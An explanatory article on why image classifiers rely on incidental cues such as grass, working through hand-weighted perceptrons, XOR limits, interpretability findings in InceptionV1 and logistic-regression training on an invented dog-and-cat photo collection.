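# Why image classifiers rely on cues that people consider irrelevant

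## How does a single artificial neuron decide that a photo shows a dog?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photo to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "dog" or "no dog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of many small arithmetic units called artificial neurons. To build one, people collect photos, known as training examples, and label each one correctly. A procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels.

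Networks built this way can be very accurate and still fail in surprising ways. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that seems to classify cows perfectly well until a cow appears away from grassland, for example on a beach. Most cows in the training photos stood on grass, so grass worked as evidence for "cow".

A cue is any property of the input that a classifier can use as evidence for a label. A dog's snout is an intended cue because people consider it part of what "dog" means. The lawn under the dog is an incidental cue because it appears in the collected photos with that label, but nobody would mention it when explaining the word. This distinction depends on people's purposes. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution to a classification problem is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often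 have clear expectations about it.

### The neuron's rule

A single neuron can already serve as a classifier, and it is small enough to work through by hand. Frank Rosenblatt developed the kind used here, the perceptron, in the 1950s and 1960s. LibreTexts' *Perceptrons*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets out how it works. Each cue enters as a number x, which is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. Each cue also has a weight w, the number by which the neuron multiplies it. A positive weight makes the cue count for the label, a negative one makes it count against, and a larger weight counts for more. The neuron adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold, the score at which it answers yes:

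score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

answer = "dog" if score ≥ threshold, otherwise "no dog"

(LibreTexts asks for a total above the threshold. With whole-number weights, "at least 4" and "more than 3" come to the same thing.)

The effect of a weight depends on the threshold. The LibreTexts chapter illustrates this with a decision about going to a cheese festival, where good weather has a weight of 6, and company and nearby public transport have weights of 2 each. With a threshold of 5, the weather alone determines the decision, because the other two weights add up to only 4. With a threshold of 3, company and transport together are enough, even in bad weather.

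*Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert's (1969) classic mathematical study of these machines, describes them as "adding up evidence obtained from many small experiments". In their definition the experiments are fixed, and the designer can choose only the weights and the threshold.

### Six photos

Suppose a designer picks four cues for dogs and sets the weights by hand. Four legs, fur and a tail get +1 each, and a snout gets +2 because it helps to tell dogs from cats. The threshold is 4. A person looks at each photo and writes down 1 for each cue that is visible and 0 for each that is not. "Snout" here means a muzzle that clearly projects from the face, so a cat gets a 0 for that cue.

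| Photo | Four legs (+1) | Fur (+1) | Tail (+1) | Snout (+2) | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador, standing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | dog (right) |
| Labrador, lying, legs and tail out of sight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | no dog (wrong) |
| Wolf | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | dog (wrong) |
| Plush dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | dog (wrong) |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no dog (right) |
| Pug, standing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no dog (wrong) |

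The neuron classifies a photo as a dog if it detects a snout and at least two of legs, fur and tail. The snout is required because the other three cues add up to only 3, which is too low to pass. Many people would accept this rule as a rough description of a dog, but only two of the neuron's six answers are right.

The neuron doesn't classify the Labrador lying down as a dog because the cues cover only what the photo shows. The dog's four legs are hidden, and a hidden leg adds zero to the total, just as a missing leg would. It classifies the wolf and the plush dog as dogs because they have every cue on the list, and none of the cues is about being domesticated or alive.

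In the section *Recognizers* of his later book *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky points out the same two faults in an imaginary chair detector. The detector becomes active when at least five of six chair features are visible. It misses a chair when too many parts are hidden, and it accepts objects that have the right parts in the wrong places, such as a seat with all four legs attached to one side.

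Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a threshold of 3, the dog neuron accepts the lying Labrador and the pug, but also the cat. Minsky describes the same tradeoff in *Generalizing*: if all the weights increase and the required total doesn't change, the chair detector accepts furniture with more of its parts hidden, but also things that aren't furniture. Changing a single weight sometimes works better. If the snout's weight is +3 instead of +2 and the threshold is back at 4, the lying Labrador scores 4 and is accepted, while the cat still scores 3 and is rejected.

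### The pug and the cat

No such adjustment rescues the pug. Its row in the table reads 1, 1, 1, 0, and so does the cat's. Whatever the weights are, both animals score

w(legs) + w(fur) + w(tail)

and two equal scores always fall on the same side of a threshold. The neuron can accept both animals or reject both. Replacing the neuron with something more powerful would not help either, since any fixed rule that receives only these four numbers has to give the pug and the cat the same answer. The Labrador, the wolf and the plush dog are stuck together in the same way, at 1, 1, 1, 1. Better weights cannot pull them apart, and a more reliable detector would need further cues.

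Minsky uses an argument of this form in *Weighing Evidence*, another section of the same book. He imagines cutting up line drawings, some made of one connected line and others of two separate lines, into tiny pieces. Every heap of pieces then contains four right-angle turns, two line endings, and the same total length of horizontal and vertical line. Adding up evidence from the pieces cannot reveal which heap came from a connected drawing, because the cutting destroyed the information about how they fitted together. Minsky and Papert proved the theorem behind this for small experiments that each examine only a limited part of the picture. They grant that an experiment with access to the whole picture could detect connectedness. But when every cue is limited to part of the picture, no choice of weights can make up for the missing information.

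Giving a pug and a cat identical inputs is less contrived than it may seem, because breeding for short faces has removed much of the difference in skull shape that their ancestors had. Drake, Revell and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-cat evolution*, recorded 47 landmarks on each of 1,810 skulls from dogs, cats and their wild relatives, and compared the shapes using a standard measure, the Procrustes distance. The flattest-faced dogs, such as pugs, and the flattest-faced cats, such as Persians, are about 0.13 apart, while wolves and wildcats, the ancestors of the two species, are 0.23 apart. The flat-faced dogs are also closer to the flat-faced cats than to the wolf, which is 0.29 away.

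The breeders' written criteria have converged as well. *Copycat evolution* (2025), an account of the study from Washington University in St. Louis, prints the American standard for the Pekingese dog next to the standard for the Persian cat. Both specify a massive head and a forehead, nose and chin in one vertical line. Face detectors designed from these two standards would use nearly the same cues.

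Still, 0.13 is not zero, and a photo of a live animal also shows ears, eyes and coat. Pugs and cats differ, but the four cues don't capture the differences.

### Adding grass

Suppose the designer notices that many of the dogs in the collection stand on lawns, and adds a fifth cue, grass, with a weight of +1. The threshold stays at 4. The neuron now accepts a pug on grass, which scores 4, but it also accepts a cat on grass, which gets the same score. A pug and a cat on a sofa each still score 3, so the neuron rejects both.

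For any animal with four visible legs, fur, a tail and no projecting snout, the score is now 3 plus the grass cue, so the neuron outputs "dog" when there is grass and "no dog" when there is none. For these animals, the output labeled "dog" therefore indicates only whether the photo contains grass.

Grass makes no difference to the result for other animals, such as a standing Labrador, which scores 5 on a sofa and 6 on a lawn and passes either way. The lying Labrador gets 3 points from its fur and snout, so it passes on a lawn but not on a sofa. Grass decides the outcome only in photos where the other cues leave the total one point short. Someone who tested the neuron only on standing Labradors would never discover that grass matters.

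How well the new neuron seems to work therefore depends on the photos used to test it. An in-distribution test uses new photos collected the same way as the training photos, while an out-of-distribution test uses photos that differ from them systematically, such as photos of dogs indoors.

In an invented example, 50 pugs and 50 cats all stand in full view, with 45 of the pugs on grass and 45 of the cats indoors, as in the photos that gave the designer the idea. The original neuron rejects all 100 animals, so it is right only about the 50 cats. The neuron with the grass cue is right about 45 pugs and 45 cats, so its accuracy is 90%. If the places are reversed, with 45 pugs indoors and 45 cats on grass, the original neuron still gets 50 right, but the one with the grass cue gets only 10. An in-distribution test would have shown the improvement from adding the grass cue but not this drop in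 accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues produced this pattern by training a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which rule a network has learned.

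The dog neuron consists of five weights and a threshold. It has no separate concept of a dog against which a suspicious total could be checked, so saying that it mistakes grass for a dog overstates what it does. The word "dog" is only the name that a person has given to one of its two outputs. Once the neuron has added the products together, a point from grass counts the same as a point from a tail. The calculation doesn't include the distinction between intended and incidental cues, even though it is obvious to the designer.

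A classifier can tell dogs from cats fairly well without any list of body parts. In 2007 Elson, Douceur and colleagues, in *Asirra*, proposed keeping automated programs off websites by asking visitors to pick out the cats among 12 photos of cats and dogs. People managed this 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. A year later Golle, in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, trained a classifier on only colour and texture. It classified 82.7% of single photos correctly, enough to solve the 12-photo challenge about one time in ten. The colours and textures in a photo include those of carpets and lawns as well as fur, and accuracy alone does not show how much each contributed.

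### Where a real network differs

In the dog example, a person does the hardest part of the job by inspecting the photo and filling in the ones and zeros. A real network receives only pixels. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* gives the example of a grey picture, 50 by 50 pixels, which enters a network as 2,500 brightness values. None of these values means "snout", and the snout may be anywhere in the frame. A single neuron can only draw a straight boundary through the space of possible pictures, while the pictures of cats fill a region with a complicated shape. Networks therefore have several layers of neurons, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

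A network builds its own cues in this way. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the process in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on a large photo collection that included about a hundred kinds of dog. Early layers respond to edges and curves, later ones respond to things like floppy ears, and layers further on combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog's head. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the units before it, much as the dog neuron does, but passes on a graded value instead of a yes or no. The researchers understood the curve detectors well enough to rebuild them by setting every weight by hand, and the copies behaved much like the originals.

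The layers can also detect how parts are arranged, which the four-cue neuron cannot. InceptionV1 has one pathway for left-facing dog heads and a mirrored one for right-facing heads. The two pathways suppress each other through negative weights, and a later layer responds to either. Some units respond to a head and neck together only when the head is on the correct side.

The four cues therefore cause the deadlock between the pug and the cat. The pixels of the two photos differ, and a network can build cues that pick up the difference. But nobody has drawn up the list of cues that it builds, and they need not match anything that people have a word for. Olah and colleagues found one unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call their general claims about such units speculative and acknowledge more sceptical research suggesting that networks rely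 mainly on texture and local patterns. On either view, the pixels show the grass as well as the dog, and a unit that responds to grass can receive a positive weight like any other.

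## What further criteria would a more reliable dog detector need?

So far, every cue on the dog neuron's list counts in favour of a dog. The designer could add two cues that count against one: hooves, with a weight of −3, and slit pupils, with a weight of −2. A cat looking into the camera in daylight would then score 1 instead of 3. The designer could lower the threshold from 4 to 3 and still reject the cat, while the pug and the Labrador lying down, which both score 3, would pass.

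### Evidence against a dog

The new weights misclassify a horse in a meadow. Its four legs, tail, long muzzle and coat, which counts as fur, add up to 5. The grass adds 1 and the hooves subtract 3. The total of 3 is just enough for the neuron to classify the horse as a dog, and without the grass it would fall short.

If the designer sets the grass weight to 0, the horse scores 2 and the neuron rejects it. But the neuron then also rejects a pug on a lawn whose tail is out of sight, because its legs and fur give it only 2 points and the grass no longer adds a third. In a collection with many such pugs and hardly any horses, this change makes the neuron less accurate. The designer could instead keep the grass weight and lower the weight of hooves to −4. The neuron would again reject the horse, but it would still accept a guinea pig on a lawn, which gets one point each for legs, fur and grass.

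With the grass weight at 0 and the threshold at 3, the neuron gives these answers:

| Photo | Legs, fur, tail, snout | Slit pupils (−2) | Hooves (−3) | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador, standing | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | dog (right) |
| Labrador, lying | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | dog (right) |
| Pug, standing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | dog (right) |
| Cat, eyes open | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no dog (right) |
| Cat, eyes closed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | dog (wrong) |
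| Horse | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no dog (right) |
| Wolf | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | dog (wrong) |
| Plush dog | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | dog (wrong) |
| Labrador beside a horse | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no dog (wrong) |

The neuron now classifies four of the original six photos correctly instead of two, but each change causes new errors. Slit pupils lower a cat's score only if the photo shows them, so a sleeping cat scores 3 again. If long grass hides a horse's hooves, the horse scores 5, even though grass itself has no weight. The lower threshold also makes the neuron classify squirrels as dogs, because they have legs, fur and a tail. The Labrador beside the horse loses three points for the horse's hooves, because the neuron receives one list of cues per photo without any record of which animal each cue came from.

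The detector still needs cues that distinguish the wolf and the plush dog from real dogs. Floppy ears are a natural candidate. *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* (Olah, 2018) describes an image classifier in which detecting a floppy ear raises the probability of the labels "Labrador Retriever" and "Beagle". If the dog neuron adds 3 for floppy ears and the threshold rises to 6, the neuron accepts the standing Labrador, which scores 8, and the pug and the lying Labrador, which score 6 each. It rejects the wolf, which stays at 5, and the sleeping cat, which stays at 3.

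Unfortunately, a German shepherd also stays at 5 because its ears are upright, while a lop-eared rabbit reaches 6. A classifier with a separate label for each breed can weight floppy ears differently for each one, but a single "dog" label has to cover both kinds of ear. The plush dog now scores 8 if its ears hang down.

### Exactly one of two

A single neuron cannot implement some requirements, such as the arrangement of parts, even when its inputs include the cues it needs. Suppose the designer records which side of the head the snout is on and which side the neck is on. In a normal dog, they are on opposite sides. The snout is on the left and the neck on the right if the dog faces left, and the reverse if it faces right.

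The scores of the two correct arrangements add up to the sum of all four weights (left snout, right snout, left neck and right neck), and so do the scores of the two incorrect arrangements. If both correct arrangements reach the threshold, this sum is at least twice the threshold, so at least one incorrect arrangement must reach it too, whatever the weights are.

A similar limit applies to alternatives, such as a head that faces left or right. A neuron with a weight of 1 for each cue and a threshold of 1 fires for either direction, but it also fires when both cues are present. A spot in a photo that yields evidence for both may well be a jumble of fur, eyes and noses. A detector for a single head should therefore fire when exactly one of the two cues is present, a condition called exclusive or (XOR). In the table, a and b are the weights of the two cues and t is the threshold.

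| Left-facing head | Right-facing head | Wanted answer | A single neuron would need | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 < t | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | a ≥ t | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | b ≥ t | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | a + b < t | 0 | 0 |

The two "yes" rows together require a + b to be at least 2t. The top row requires t to be positive, so 2t is greater than t, and a + b must also be greater than t. But the bottom row requires a + b to be less than t, so no choice of weights lets one neuron satisfy all four rows.

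Three neurons in two layers can detect when exactly one of the two heads is present. Neuron A gives the left-facing head a weight of +1 and the right-facing head −1, and neuron B does the reverse. Both have a threshold of 1, so each is active only when its own head is present and the other is absent. A final neuron gives A and B a weight of +1 each and also has a threshold of 1, so it is active when either of them is. A similar network can check that the snout and neck are on opposite sides. One neuron is active when the snout is on the left and the neck is on the right, another detects the mirror image, and a final neuron is active when either of them is.

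The designer could also add "exactly one head" to the list as a separate cue, but then the person who fills in the list does the work of the extra layer. Ten cues form 45 pairs, which is still manageable, but a 50-by-50-pixel picture has about 3.1 million pairs of pixels.

### Surroundings and unknown objects

A reliable detector should also give the same answer when the same dog moves from a lawn to a sofa. This condition applies to pairs of photos, while a weight only determines what a cue contributes to one photo. Setting the grass weight to 0 meets the condition if the surroundings don't affect any other cue on the list, but the example of the horse in long grass shows that they can. A network that receives pixels has no grass weight to set to 0, because the same pixel may show lawn in one photo and fur in the next. Making trained networks less dependent on surroundings therefore takes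 other methods.

A classifier can also mislabel photos of things that its designer never considered. Many classifiers compute a score for each label and output the one with the highest score. Suppose a second neuron detects cats, with +1 each for legs, fur and tail, +2 for slit pupils and −2 for a snout. The horse scores 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". If such a classifier has only these two labels, it outputs "dog", although 2 is below the dog neuron's threshold.

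A third answer, "neither", solves this case if the classifier gives it whenever no score reaches 3. But the classifier would then also answer "neither" for a curled-up pug that shows only fur. The rule does not help with the plush dog, which scores 5, because an unfamiliar object can have many of the right cues.

A low score is also ambiguous. The photo of the Labrador beside the horse scores 2 because strong evidence against a dog largely cancels strong evidence for one. A pug with a hidden tail also scores 2, but because there is little evidence either way. To treat the two photos differently, the classifier would have to keep separate totals of the evidence for and against a dog, which again takes more than one neuron.

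### Dog heads in InceptionV1

Neurons A and B resemble the mirrored dog-head pathways in InceptionV1, whose weights were learned in training. Olah and colleagues followed the two pathways through three layers and found that they suppress each other at every step. They call detecting two cases separately and then combining them "unioning over cases", and they note that the mutual suppression gives the circuit some XOR-like properties. The circuit is not a strict XOR, because the units pass on graded values and activity in one pathway may only weaken the other's response.

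A head's effect on a later unit depends on where the head is, because a small grid of weights links two units in neighbouring layers, with one weight for each relative position. The same head can raise the later unit's activity in one place and lower it or have no effect in another. In units that respond to heads facing in either direction, the area where a head raises activity extends from the centre towards a different side depending on which way the head faces, so the snouts can end up at the same point.

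Olah and colleagues support this account with several kinds of evidence. They generated images that activate a unit as strongly as possible. Because the procedure adds only what increases the activity, these images show what causes it. They also collected the photos that activate the unit most and read the connections between units from the weights. They were somewhat surprised that training had separated the two directions, because a unit that responds to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler.

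*Zoom In* notes, however, that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors by more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways. The existence of those pathways therefore doesn't show that the network depends on them, and a jumble of head parts might still activate the final units through the direct routes. Editing the weights and seeing whether the responses change as predicted would test this directly, but in *Zoom In* that was still a plan.

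Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, later found a similar pattern in the same network with a different method. The method uses sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to describe a layer's activity as a few active features from a long list. Features for animals facing left and animals facing right feed into one animal feature in the next layer, which feeds into features for fluffy white fur and for dog legs. This is one example circuit in a small preprint by a single author. It is also not very clear what the two directions combine into, because Bozoukov describes the middle feature in one place as detecting animal faces and in another as detecting animals near the bottom of the picture.

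InceptionV1 also contains a car detector, which responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several units that mainly seemed to detect dogs. They call this superposition, and they think it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. The arrangement works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

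A toy version needs two units, one for poodles and one for beagles. A poodle activates only the poodle unit, a beagle activates only the beagle unit, and a car activates both. A later neuron can detect cars by requiring both units to be active, so cars don't need a dedicated unit. The scheme fails when a poodle and a beagle are next to each other, because the later neuron then wrongly detects a car.

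### What a single unit stands for

Superposition makes it risky to name a unit after the pictures that activate it. In the toy version, someone who looked only at photos of dogs would call the poodle unit a poodle detector and never learn that it also responds to cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and later work has also found such units in newer vision models. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores units by how similar their activating images are to each other. Features from sparse autoencoders score higher than the original neurons. When people compared pairs of units, they mostly chose the higher-scoring one as more focused on a single concept.

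Sparse autoencoders only approximate the network they describe. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by examining the terms that a neuron adds up. Its example is a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. For each image region that strongly activates this neuron, the method lists the contribution of every neuron in the previous layer, which is that neuron's activity multiplied by the weight of its connection. Dogs and violins may produce the same total from different contributions, so a clustering algorithm can separate them without labels.

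The method then splits the unit into subunits. It assigns each weight to the subunits for which it matters most, or shares it equally if none stands out. The divided weights add up to the original ones, so the network's output stays the same. This separates dogs from violins, but not necessarily from grass. If grass contributes to the total whenever there is a dog, nothing in the clustering keeps it out of the dog subunit.

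Recent results from language models give more support to using single neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They kept the activity of the neurons that seemed to matter and replaced the rest with averages. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form, which is comparable to the best results with sparse autoencoders. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) builds on this idea by searching for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

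A small group of neurons that controls a behaviour can still include neurons that each respond to several concepts. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are learned substitutes for a layer of a language model. Neurons were about as focused on one concept as transcoder features when judged by the texts that activated them most strongly, but noticeably less focused when judged by texts sampled from the whole range of activity. If vision models behave in the same way, a unit may respond moderately to many other things even if the ten photos that activate it most strongly all show dogs, and those moderate responses can decide the result when a classification is close.

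### Why the list of criteria does not close

Each repair of the hand-weighted neuron handled one counterexample but failed on another. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a reason to doubt that the designer only needs to find the right criteria. He argued that the things we call games need not have any one feature in common, but may be connected by overlapping similarities, like the members of a family.

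In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested the idea on everyday categories. They write the pattern as AB, BC, CD, DE, where each item shares a letter with another but no letter appears in all of them. In their first experiment, 400 students listed the attributes of 120 items, 20 from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. Four categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Even a shared attribute, such as "you eat it" for fruit, could be of little use for distinguishing the category from others.

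People often insist that there must be more common features than this. Rosch and Mervis suggest that they are thinking of typical examples. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks of cars and buses will easily find common features, as will a designer who thinks of Labradors. The instructions given to students in another experiment use dogs as an example, describing a retriever as a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese as a less doggy one.

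Rosch and Mervis found that members of specific categories, such as chair and car, share many more attributes than members of broader ones, such as furniture, and "dog" is about as specific as "chair". But a detector needs features that all dogs have and other things lack. Nearly all dogs have four legs and fur, but so do cats. Requiring floppy ears would help exclude wolves, but it would also exclude German shepherds. A biologist can define dogs by their ancestry, which excludes wolves and plush toys, but ancestry isn't visible in a photo.

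A weighted sum handles this better than a checklist because no single cue has to be present. A hairless dog that stands in full view and has a projecting snout still scores 4. But a weighted sum can't accept AB and CD while rejecting AC and BD, whatever the weights, because the two accepted pairs together contain the same four letters as the two rejected pairs.

People can learn such categories without a definition. In another of Rosch and Mervis's experiments, 30 students sorted strings of letters and digits into two categories. No symbol occurred in all six strings of a category, and nobody told the students a rule. They guessed each string's category and heard whether they were right, until they made no mistakes in two rounds. Strings that shared more symbols with the rest of their category were easier to sort. In one version, students made an average of 2.4 errors on the strings that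 shared the most and 9.5 on those that shared the fewest.

This is a reason to let examples set the weights, as they do in Rosch and Mervis's measure of family resemblance. Like the dog neuron's score, their measure is a weighted sum, and each attribute's weight is the number of category members that have it. They relate it to an older measure, cue validity, which also takes other categories into account. A cue's validity for a category is the number of times the cue occurs with that category divided by the total number of times it occurs.

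In the invented collection of 50 pugs and 50 cats, four legs and fur each have a cue validity of 0.5 for dogs, because all the cats have them too. Grass has a validity of 0.9, because it appears with 45 pugs and 5 cats.

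## How do training examples set the weights?

Counting how often a cue goes with a label yields one set of weights, but it doesn't check whether the weighted sum gives right answers. Training makes this check by comparing the neuron's answers with the labels, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The simplest version for a yes-or-no question is logistic regression. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a neural network as a series of logistic regression classifiers stacked on top of each other.

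### Loss and gradient descent

In logistic regression, the neuron adds up its weighted cues as before, but it converts the score into a probability instead of a plain yes or no:

probability of "dog" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. The neuron outputs "dog" if the probability is above 50%, so the threshold for the score is now 0.

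The loss measures how far these probabilities are from the correct labels. For one photo, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the neuron gave to the correct label. If the photo shows a dog and the neuron gives "dog" 90%, the loss is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. The goal of training is to minimize the average loss over all the training photos.

Gradient descent approaches this minimum in small steps. At each step, the procedure calculates how steeply the average loss would rise or fall if a weight increased slightly, and then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a hiker who wants to reach the river at the bottom of a canyon and always walks in the steepest downhill direction. For logistic regression, the rule is short:

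change in weight = learning rate × average of (label − probability) × cue

The label is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. The difference between the label and the probability is the neuron's error on a photo, so photos with large errors change the weights most. People choose the learning rate, which scales the size of the steps. Quanta Magazine describes a simpler kind of training in which the weights change only after a wrong answer. In logistic regression, right answers also change the weights, unless the neuron gave the right answer a probability of 100%.

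Jurafsky and Martin work through one training step with a favourable film review that contains three positive words and two negative ones. All weights start at 0. After the step, the weight for negative words is positive, only because two of them appeared in a favourable review. They expect later unfavourable reviews to make that weight negative. An incidental cue in a photo collection can gain weight in the same way, but if it almost always appears with the label, few later examples reduce its weight.

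### The first step with 200 photos

A hypothetical collection contains 100 dog photos and 100 cat photos. A person has noted whether each one shows a snout and whether it shows grass. The person saw a snout in 90 of the dog photos and in 10 of the cat photos, where a cat in profile seemed to have one. There is grass in 95 of the dog photos and 5 of the cat photos. Within each species the two cues are independent, so a dog on grass is no more likely to show its snout than a dog on a sofa.

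In the earlier examples, an absent cue had the value 0 and added nothing to the score. Here a cue is +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, so a missing snout counts as evidence for a cat.

With both weights at 0, the neuron gives every photo a probability of 50%. A dog on grass contributes (1 − 0.5) × 1 = +0.5 to the change in the grass weight. A cat away from grass contributes the same amount, because (0 − 0.5) × (−1) is also +0.5. The 5 dogs away from grass and the 5 cats on grass contribute −0.5 each. With a learning rate of 1, the first step is therefore:

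grass: (190 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.45

snout: (180 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.40

The threshold stays at 0 because the collection has as many cats as dogs and the cues are equally reliable for both.

Grass has the larger weight after this one step. The next step adds only 0.28 to the grass weight and 0.23 to the snout weight. The changes are smaller because the neuron's probabilities are now closer to most of the labels, and smaller errors produce smaller changes. After 10 steps, the weights are about 1.6 for grass and 1.2 for the snout, and after 100 steps they are about 2.7 and 2.0.

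### Where the weights settle

The values that the weights approach follow from the counts. A visible snout is 9 times as common among the dogs as among the cats (90 to 10), and grass is 19 times as common (95 to 5). The collection has equal numbers of dogs and cats, and the cues are independent within each species, so the two ratios multiply. A photo with both cues is 9 × 19 = 171 times as likely to show a dog as a cat. A neuron can only add, but logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

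weight of the snout = ln(90/10) = 2.20

weight of grass = ln(95/5) = 2.94

The score of a photo with both cues is then 5.14, the logarithm of 171. A score in logistic regression is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of "dog" divided by the probability of "cat".

The table shows all four combinations of cues. If the cues are independent, the top row would hold 85.5 dogs, so the table doubles the collection to 200 dogs and 200 cats to avoid fractions while keeping the proportions the same.

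| Snout | Grass | Dogs | Cats | Score | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 171 | 1 | +5.14 | 99.4% |
| no | yes | 19 | 9 | +0.75 | 68% |
| yes | no | 9 | 19 | −0.75 | 32% |
| no | no | 1 | 171 | −5.14 | 0.6% |

In every row, the probability equals the share of dogs among the photos with those cues, so the weights stop changing. For example, of the 28 photos with grass but no snout, 19 show dogs and 9 show cats. Each dog photo raises the grass weight by 9/28 of a unit and each cat photo lowers it by 19/28, so these changes cancel out.

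Grass now outweighs the snout whenever the two cues conflict. A cat on grass with no visible snout scores 2.944 − 2.197 = +0.75, so the neuron gives it a 68% probability of being a dog. A dog on a sofa with a visible snout scores −0.75, so the neuron classifies it as a cat.

### Right by its own measure

When the two cues disagree, the neuron's answer always matches the grass cue, so it gives the same answers as the rule "dog if there is grass, otherwise cat". That rule classifies 95% of the photos correctly, while a rule that uses only the snout classifies 90% correctly. No rule based on these two cues does better than 95% on this collection, because the neuron already gives the more common answer in each row of the table.

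The loss gives the same ranking. It starts at 0.69, when both weights are 0, and can fall to 0.33 with the snout alone, 0.20 with grass alone, and 0.12 with both cues. Gradient descent therefore worked as designed when it gave grass its weight, because it found the weights with the lowest loss.

The link between grass and dogs is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. The training loss doesn't account for this. In a new set of photos with grass in half of the dog photos and half of the cat photos, the trained neuron is right only 50% of the time, while the snout rule is still right 90% of the time. The neuron's average loss rises to 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 of an untrained neuron that gives every photo a 50% chance of being a dog, because the trained neuron assigns high probabilities to many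 of its wrong answers.

If the designer retrains the neuron on such balanced photos, the grass weight goes to ln(50/50) = 0 and the snout weight goes to 2.20 again. It makes no difference whether retraining starts from zero or from the old weights, because the loss of this neuron has a single minimum. (With a real collection, someone must first notice that grass matters and record which photos contain it.)

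Partial balance also helps. With grass in 70 dog photos and 30 cat photos, its weight is ln(70/30) = 0.85, which is too small to override the snout, so the neuron classifies 90% of the test photos correctly whether or not grass goes with dogs in them. But grass still affects the probabilities. The neuron gives a cat with no visible snout a 21% probability of being a dog if the photo shows grass and 5% if it doesn't, and in a neuron with more cues that difference could change a close decision.

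Grass is the dominant cue in the original collection because it is the more accurate of two imperfect cues. An incidental cue can also dominate an intended cue that is always accurate. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a small network when almost no training examples contradict the incidental cue.

### Why a held-out test misses the fault

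The usual in-distribution test uses photos held out from training. A more thorough version is cross-validation, in which people divide the collection into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

None of this helps with grass, because grass appears with dogs about as often in each of the ten parts, so the neuron will get about 95% on each. If the designer uses the held-out photos to choose between the trained neuron and the snout rule, the neuron will score five percentage points higher. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that training, by definition, leaves performance on other kinds of data undetermined, because it measures errors only on data of one kind.

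The held-out photos contain some evidence of the fault. The neuron gets every dog away from grass and every cat on grass wrong, and makes no other errors. Sorting the results by surroundings would reveal this pattern, but it is hard to see in the average because such photos make up only 5% of the collection. If the collection had none of them, the results would show no sign of the fault.

### A taxonomy of decision rules

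Geirhos and colleagues use this difference between tests to sort decision rules that fit the training data into three kinds. An overfitted rule fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on those examples but fails on systematically different data in which the incidental cue no longer goes with the label. The intended solution works on both kinds of new data.

The 200 photos provide an approximate example of each, although none of the rules that use the cues is perfect.

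| Decision rule | Training photos | New photos, same kind | New photos, grass in half of each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "dog" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| List of the 200 photos and their labels, coin toss for any other photo | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Trained neuron | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Snout only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

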